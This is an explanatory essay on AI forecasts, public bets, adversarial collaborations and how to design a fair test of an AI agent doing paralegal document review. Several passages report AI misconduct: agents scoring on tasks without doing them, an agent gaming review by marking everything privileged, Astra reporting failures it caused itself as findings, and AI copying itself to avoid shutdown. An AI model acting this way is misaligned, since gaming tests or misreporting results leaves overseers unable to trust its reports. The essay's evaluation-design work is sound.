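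In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had passed the public's year-end forecast and come close to the other two.

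The same wave repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers use a scale that runs up to 10, where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| Average forecast | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

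The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of events apparently narrowed the gap more than months of paid persuasion did in 2022, although the 2022 effort involved different people and a different question. Superforecasters now expect an AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks sooner than experts do, with a median date of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The public's forecasts barely changed, so the gap between experts and the public grew.

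The panel's date for AGI is a forecast of what the panel will say, which isn't quite the same as a forecast of what AI will do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it around 2050. The definition requires an AI system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

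That difference led to a dispute over an earlier wave. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that people had probably misread a long question that asked them to predict the panel's future verdict on AI progress. The institute corrected its description of the question but said that the main findings still held. To separate views about AI from views about the panel, titotal recommended also asking directly how likely the progress was. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's ninth wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

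### Forecasts that were too high

Some of the best-known predictions have failed because they overestimated AI progress. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true, the one that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In March 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

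The Ledger also lists Sam Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce in 2025 as a miss, which is debatable because Altman said only that this "may" happen. The site is anonymous and collects the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Its 20% success rate is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in general, although Hinton's and Musk's predictions were clearly wrong.

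Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over 18 months and judged the enthusiasts' record more favourably. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took "six months" from a chief executive to mean 6 to 18 months would have done quite well. Amodei's prediction about code fits that rule better than Hinton's about radiologists, who still have jobs long after his five years ran out. Todd also marks his own forecasts as too slow, so they give him no obvious reason to flatter the enthusiasts, but he has long argued that AGI could come by 2030.

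The timing of results can distort any such scorecard. If a sceptic says AI won't do something before 2035 and an enthusiast says it will, the sceptic can be proved wrong at any time, but the enthusiast can't be proved wrong until 2035. When progress is fast, the settled forecasts will therefore include many failed ones from sceptics, while equally bad forecasts from enthusiasts are still open. Questions about a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, avoid this problem because both sides get their results at the same time.

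### Three public bets

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would be able to follow complicated instructions by June 2025. They agreed on five scenes, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would get ten tries at each scene. Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for at least three of the five scenes.

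Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. That version of Imagen avoided drawing people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected to the substitution and to details they thought were wrong, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw the scenes as described, and he claimed the win again with much stronger evidence. He was right that better models would fix the problem, but he and his readers had disagreed about what counted as fixing it. The bet took three months on his first reading of the terms and nearly three years on a strict reading.

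In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of the economist Bryan Caplan's midterms, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett bet him that by the end of January 2029 an AI would be able to get an A on at least five of six of his exams. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan had discussed the answers online, so GPT-4 might have seen them. He therefore tried a new exam, and GPT-4 got an A on that too.

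Two A's fell short of the five out of six that the bet required, but Caplan conceded that he would probably lose. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, but that "GPT-4 is the wolf". He had chosen the test, marked it himself and expected it to reward understanding over memory, so he could not easily dismiss the result. However, the bet could not settle whether a model that passes an economics exam would make a good economist.

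Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's list of ten tasks is the basis of a bet that runs to the end of 2027, with the loser giving money to a charity of the winner's choice. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them. In short, the tasks are to:

- follow a new film and explain what happens in it;
- read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters;
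- write accurate, engaging short biographies;
- learn almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

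With a year left, some of these tasks look close to being achieved. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence on the game task, although those games are simpler than commercial ones. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are strong evidence on the last task. The discovery task is harder to judge, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and the terms allow little or no human involvement.

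Marcus needs at least three failures to win. If the judges find neither a prize-worthy book nor a prize-worthy screenplay, he has two. The bug-free code task could be the third, since a single fault in 10,000 lines might count as failure. The result could therefore depend on how strictly the judges read terms like "bug-free" and "Pulitzer-caliber". But this bet covers far more kinds of ability than one examination or five pictures, so a clear result would be more informative.

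### Studying a disagreement with an opponent

A bet pays whichever side is right, but neither side has to understand the other. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted scientific opponents to do more than criticise each other's papers. In what he called adversarial collaboration, they design a study together, agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean, and publish the result whoever it favours, often with a neutral colleague as arbiter.

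One of Kahneman's own joint studies resolved a disagreement about income and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's daily happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their 2023 paper reported that happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off for the unhappiest fifth, so each had been right about part of the population. They could resolve the disagreement because the answer was already in data they both trusted.

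Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, publishing the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are factual questions that would change at least one side's mind once answered, preferably by 2030.

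| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The discussion may not have caused even the fall from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after GPT-4's release. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap.

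One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answers from a typical pair of participants implied that learning the outcome would, on average, shrink the gap between them by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The institute gives an example that shows why even a fairly informative question narrows the disagreement so little. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. These changes are large in relative terms, but either way the estimate stays far below 20%. If a single question were likely to close most of the gap, the two sides would probably already have noticed it and disagreed less.

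The project did identify where the two groups disagreed. Both the concerned participants and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%.

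This helps explain why recent benchmark results haven't ended the argument about risk. Participants found that progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what humans did to less intelligent species. A faster model doesn't show which comparison fits better. But a disagreement about what AI can do next year should have better cruxes than one about the end of the century.

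### What would change Narayanan's mind?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. Narayanan, a co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", thinks AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, which takes time because data arrives slowly and customers won't tolerate many serious mistakes. Cotra thinks AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, then apply them to messier work with little extra practice.

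They agreed that this transfer of skill was worth testing. Narayanan said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world ability almost entirely in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client.

Cotra then asked about particular results, such as a small team building an agent that was reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He said it would also be "a big shift" if a general assistant in 2025 or 2026 could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it, or if there was evidence that AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, make purchases and move significant amounts of money.

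These observations are much better than a general promise to follow the evidence, and we can compare them with what has happened. GPT-6 Astra can operate browsers and office programs, but it still lacks the reliability most people want from something that spends their money. Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's own research under human supervision, which is a step towards the third observation but falls short of it. This evidence should have moved Narayanan some way towards Cotra's view, but it is hard to say how far because they set no success rates. Cotra asked most of the questions, and said less about what would move her towards his view.

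Narayanan also argued that forecasting questions with a clear yes or no answer tend to be narrow, and that a claim such as "the outside world limits the speed of AI" is too broad for any one of them to test. He would rather collect many indicators and judge which general view they fit best. This guards against precise but irrelevant tests, but it also gives both sides more room to see what they expect in the evidence.

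### Do AI systems match the best forecasters?

In 2026 forecasting itself became the subject of a dispute about AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with forecasts superforecasters made in July 2024. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

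Human forecasters' lead over AI models has shrunk. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found them ahead of the human crowd but well behind a group of experts. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. In 2026, the institute that runs ForecastBench announced that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters".

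A finding that two forecasters are indistinguishable is weaker than it sounds, because the test can simply be too small to separate them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises broader objections in *Not So Fast*. It complains that the institute compares improving models with a human score frozen in 2024. The superforecasters behind that score worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. The models also answer different questions from the humans, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty.

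Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Many concern prices, temperatures or sports results, where access to data helps more than judgement does. On questions from prediction markets, a model may just copy the market price, which would let it score as well as a good crowd without adding anything to the crowd's forecast. The institute itself had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was given.

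As a counterexample, Good Judgment points to the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision in September 2025. Its superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But this is one case, chosen by a company that sells forecasts, and the advantage was tiny. A forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of 0.0064, compared with zero for 100%.

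The superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the models caught up. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports their forecasts from an earlier wave of the expert panel. Their median date for AI to beat the benchmark was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. Many also argued that beating it wouldn't mean much. One forecaster noted that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. Because the superforecasters gave these reasons in advance, we can't dismiss them as excuses for losing.

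Another test produced a different result. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, three times by a statistically significant margin. In May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot on its leaderboard. People write this test's questions by hand, and the bots can search the news. If the trend on each benchmark continues, AI will reach parity with human forecasters around November 2026 on ForecastBench and June 2027 on Metaculus. Both projections assume that human forecasters don't improve, although they now use AI too.

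The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, which would address the complaint about the frozen baseline but not the one about the questions. Good Judgment wants a continuous public contest in which decision-makers choose the questions and forecasters can revise their answers. Those rules suit the way its own teams work, just as a large set of data questions suits a model, which fatigue doesn't affect. Both sides now largely accept the scores but disagree about which contest counts as forecasting.

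## How can a disagreement about AI capability be turned into a test?

Arguments about which contest counts are easier to settle before anyone knows the result. Two people who disagree about what AI can do can design a test together in this order:

1. State the claim without the disputed word.
2. Find a crux.
3. Name the AI system and the date.
4. Draw tasks at random from real work.
5. Fix the agent's tools and the effort that goes into setting it up.
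6. Choose the people to compare it with.
7. Set a passing standard and a cost limit.
8. Appoint graders who won't know who did the work.
9. Write down what each person will conclude from each possible result.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are lawyers at the same firm. Ruth says an AI agent can do a junior paralegal's document review, and Omar says it can't. In a lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over documents that bear on the case, so a junior paralegal reads through emails and contracts and marks the relevant ones. The paralegal also sets aside any that are privileged, such as confidential legal advice, because the firm may withhold those.

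### From a slogan to a claim

The words "can do" are too vague to test. In more precise terms, Ruth expects a supervising lawyer to accept the agent's work without changes about 95% of the time, while Omar expects about 80%. They can test these estimates by measuring how often the work is accepted unchanged.

Omar and Ruth also need to check that the agent's success rate would affect their decisions. Omar says that at 95% he would give the agent the firm's routine reviews, and Ruth says that at 80% she would leave them with the paralegals, so the success rate is a crux for both. If it turns out that Omar would refuse even at 95% because he thinks clients would object, they should ask the clients instead of measuring the success rate.

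They specify GPT-6.2 Astra, as OpenAI supplies it on 11 January 2027, as the model to test, and they record the settings. A pass would be little evidence about what a cheaper model can do, and a failure might be out of date by the summer.

### Choosing the tasks

Ruth and Omar have to decide what counts as one task. METR wouldn't call a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A review of 10,000 documents can be divided in the same way, so they define a task as reviewing a batch of 50 documents using the written instructions for that case, which takes a paralegal about an hour.

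Ruth and Omar list every review the firm finished last year, have a computer draw 32 cases at random, and take one batch from each. If they chose the batches themselves, Ruth might pick tidy contracts and Omar might pick bad scans and rambling email chains. They would learn much less from 32 batches from a single lawsuit, because an agent that misunderstood the case could fail them all. Neither may withdraw a batch after seeing it, because developers held back some tasks from METR's second trial, and that may have hidden much of AI's benefit.

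People testing a broader claim can also disagree about which fields to sample. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval includes tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including law and chip design, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking the best models in the fields where they matter most, but the results can't support a claim about office work in general.

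A model may also have seen test items in training, so a high score may partly measure memory. Court filings are often public, so Ruth and Omar use only unpublished documents. They can also compare results on cases that were in the news with results on obscure ones. METR can make a similar comparison because about 15% of its tasks are public, and models typically perform similarly on the public and private ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR requires companies that run models for it not to retain the private tasks, which keeps those tasks out of future training data, and a law firm needs the same promise to protect its clients.

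### Setting up the agent

To avoid weak elicitation, METR first tries each model on a small practice set, where it chooses the agent software and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model on a larger, separate set of tasks, with six attempts at each.

Ruth has the most reason to get a good performance out of the agent, so she sets it up. She gets ten practice batches and two weeks, after which nobody may change anything. Without a deadline, she could always say that another week would have made the difference. The practice batches are separate from the test so that Omar can't say she tuned the agent to it.

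Graders also have to look for cheating. METR uses keyword searches and AI models to flag runs in which an agent may have scored well without doing the task, and several people review the flagged runs. In document review, an agent could avoid missing privileged documents by marking nearly everything as privileged, so graders must count false alarms as errors too.

### Choosing the people

The choice of human comparison can drastically change a result. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes a time horizon based on where an AI's success curve crosses the human one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the crossing point falls to 35.9 minutes. When two curves run close together, a small change in either can move their crossing point a long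 way. The estimated date at which AI would match people moved much less, from early to late 2026.

For comparison, Ruth and Omar also have the lawyers grade some batches from the firm's first-year paralegals, who work to their usual deadlines. The lawyers won't accept all of these, just as the software maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human fixes. If the lawyers accept 85% of the batches, an agent with the same rate matches the paralegals but falls short of Ruth's 95%. Ruth and Omar therefore need to decide beforehand whether to test the agent against a fixed rate or against the paralegals. They choose the fixed rate, since that is what they disagree about.

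### The passing standard and the cost limit

A batch passes only if a lawyer would use it without changes. Partial credit would measure something different. When Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, the best ones, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

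One mistake can make an otherwise good report misleading, even if the report meets most of the items on a checklist. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, also uses an all-or-nothing standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index's main score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's.

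The cost limit should include people's time. If a paralegal costs the firm $60 an hour and a lawyer costs $300, then 12 extra minutes of a lawyer's checking per batch would cancel the saving from an hour of paralegal work. A limit also stops Ruth from running the agent a hundred times on each batch and having someone pick the best result. METR now has a dollar measure of how cost-effectively agents solve problems, called the "expenditure horizon", according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

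### Grading without knowing the source

Two lawyers with no stake in the argument grade the batches, and a third decides when they disagree. A grader who knows that a machine did the work may look harder for faults, or be more forgiving because the result is impressive for a machine. The graders therefore see every batch in the same spreadsheet format, without comments or time stamps that might show who did it.

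At the end, the graders guess the source of each batch. If they are right far more often than chance, the grading wasn't blind. Ruth and Omar also slip in a few batches with deliberate mistakes to see whether the graders notice.

### How many batches?

The number of batches depends on how far apart the two predictions are and how much risk of a wrong verdict Ruth and Omar will accept. They allow a 5% chance that an agent with a true success rate of 80% passes by luck, and they want an agent with a rate of 95% to have an 80% chance of passing. Statisticians call these a one-sided 5% level and 80% power. The usual approximation, based on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, gives

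n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / (0.95 − 0.80)]² ≈ 31.5

so they need 32 batches. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the curve that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. Before the agent starts, they write down what each result will mean:

| Batches accepted, out of 32 | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|
| 30 or more | Omar accepts that the rate is above 80%, and the firm gives the agent its routine reviews |
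| 28 or 29 | Neither has won, and they need a larger test |
| 27 or fewer | Ruth accepts that the rate is below 95%, and the paralegals keep the work |

If the true rate is 80%, the agent has about a 3% chance of getting 30 or more. If it is 95%, the agent has about a 2% chance of getting 27 or fewer. But a true rate of 88% could easily produce any of the three results, because 32 batches are too few to measure the rate precisely.

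Smaller differences need far more batches. Telling 90% from 95% would take about 184 batches. If Ruth and Omar instead wanted to know whether the agent was better than the paralegals, they would have to estimate both rates, and telling 80% from 95% would take about 60 batches from each. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's comparison used 11 tasks. Even if those were a random sample of Epoch AI's work, 11 failures out of 11 would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 24%.

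### Why high-stakes disputes are costly to settle

Suppose Omar cares most about privileged documents, since a missed one could reveal the client's strategy to the other side. He will trust the agent only if it misses fewer than 1% of them. To show this, the agent would have to catch about 300 in a row, because an agent that misses exactly 1% would catch that many only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

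Good agents would also often fail that test. One that misses only 0.5% of privileged documents, half the rate Omar allows, would fail 78% of the time. To give such an agent an 80% chance of passing, Ruth and Omar would need about 2,000 privileged documents and a rule that permits a few misses.

If 2% of the firm's documents are privileged, finding 300 requires reviewing 15,000 documents, or 300 batches. At half an hour of a lawyer's time per batch, grading would cost $45,000, compared with $4,800 for the original 32 batches. They could save money by filling the batches with privileged documents from old cases, but then the batches would no longer resemble ordinary work.

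Long tasks make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, took the AI 19 days and cost $2,600. Three hundred such runs would cost $780,000, and a newer model might well be out before anyone had graded them. People with very high standards can therefore correctly say for a long time that nobody has shown a system to be safe enough, even when the system is safe enough.

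### Publishing the whole curve

Ruth and Omar's verdict is of limited use to a firm with different standards. They should also publish success rates for different task lengths, quality standards and spending limits. For example, they could give separate rates for batches that take 20 minutes, an hour and a day, and for work that a lawyer can use unchanged or after five minutes of corrections. A firm that rarely handles privileged documents could then find the figure that applies to it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend something similar for METR's data, because a chart of success against the time humans take is a more complete summary than a single 50% horizon.

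But dividing the results leaves few tasks in each group. If the agent passes seven of eight day-long batches, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to over 99%. Kan and colleagues have 206 tasks, an average of about 19 per field, so they too would struggle to tell an 80% success rate from a 95% one within one field. Ruth and Omar should therefore base their verdict on the result they agreed on in advance. If they chose a result after seeing the curve, each could probably find a group of batches that supported their side.

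### How tests wear out

When a benchmark score matters, developers have a reason to aim for it, and Hong and colleagues say that they sometimes train models to the benchmark, as a school might teach its students to the SAT. The score may then rise more than the ability it is supposed to measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round of Epoch AI's tests, six models attempted its employees' tasks, and all six, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell short of the employee standard. This is a good reason to test models on work that developers haven't seen, though it doesn't prove that anyone trained these models to benchmarks, since the tasks may just be harder.

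Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* suggests choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. Ruth and Omar could draw 32 new cases every six months and give each batch to both the old agent and its successor. They could then measure progress without reusing tasks that a developer might have seen.

Test designers should keep a record of any tasks they retire. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. That makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but anyone who cites the 65% score as a measure of AI's ability to do Epoch AI's work should remember that it excludes a task AI could already usually do.

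Even a fair test stops being informative when it becomes too easy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the academic benchmark MMLU as a typical case. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Small differences between the best models could therefore be random noise.

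METR's time horizon becomes harder to estimate as models improve, because a good estimate requires a model to still fail plenty of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, none of which would have taken a person more than about 30 hours. As a result, the interval around its 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

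In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set, raising the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval around Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. By May, METR was warning that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

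The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would bring the cost to $32,000 per task. Another 31 long tasks would cost about $1 million. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to spend four weeks on a test.

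For 29% of its tasks, including most of the long ones, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long a person would take instead of a measured time, according to METR and to Nguyen and Fithian. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around METR's results by only 14%, so the shortage of long tasks was probably the bigger problem for Opus 4.6. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues still say in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

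### When the loser blames the test

If the agent fails, Ruth may blame faulty software, and if it passes, Omar may say that the batches were too easy. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985), using the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other teams built detectors and found nothing, but Weber's supporters could reply that those detectors didn't work properly.

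Collins called this the "experimenters' regress". To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect, but they needed a working detector to learn that. The same problem arises if Ruth trusts only tests that the agent passes and Omar trusts only tests that it fails.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can often check an instrument separately from the result in dispute. Weber's critics fed artificial pulses into the detectors and found that their own methods detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape. The check therefore didn't end the argument by itself, but it made his position harder to defend.

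Ruth and Omar can do something similar. Before the real test, the agent should pass a few batches that they both consider easy, to show that the software works. They can check the grading by seeing whether the graders catch the deliberate mistakes. They should also list the faults that would void a result, such as a crash halfway through a batch, and let an outsider who hasn't seen the scores rule on any complaint.

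Some complaints about tests are justified. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed a group of benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge four others. METR revised its estimates in March 2026 because of a mistake in its statistical method. A correction like this is fair even after the results are known, as long as the tester applies it to every model, not just the one with the surprising score.

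METR's critics have also made checkable complaints. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone replying from METR's side said that METR had tried other agent software, including Claude Code and Codex, and accepted that the shortage of long tasks is a "real problem". By contrast, Naam and those who extend METR's trend have never agreed on a test, so each side can treat the other's data as a poor measure of what AI can do.

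### What no test can settle

Even if the agent passes, Ruth will have shown only that it can review documents, which is one part of a paralegal's job. Brand and Burnham (2026) make the same point in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* about three benchmarks of paid work, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. High scores on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish. Ruth and Omar could test that broader claim by giving an agent a paralegal's entire workload for several months, but that test would cost much more.

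Tests would not settle some other disagreements. Suppose Omar accepts that the agent passed but denies that it "understands" the documents. If he can't name anything it will get wrong as a result, the remaining disagreement is about what "understand" means.

They may also have different values. Suppose both accept that the agent is cheaper and just as accurate, but Omar wants to keep the paralegals because reviewing documents teaches them the law. A test could measure how much the paralegals learn this way, but it couldn't determine how much profit the partners should give up to train them.

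Ruth and Omar also cannot sample cases from 2050 to find out whether law firms will still employ paralegals then. They can test what each of them expects over the next year or two, but the Forecasting Research Institute found in its studies that people can be right about the near future and still disagree about the distant one.
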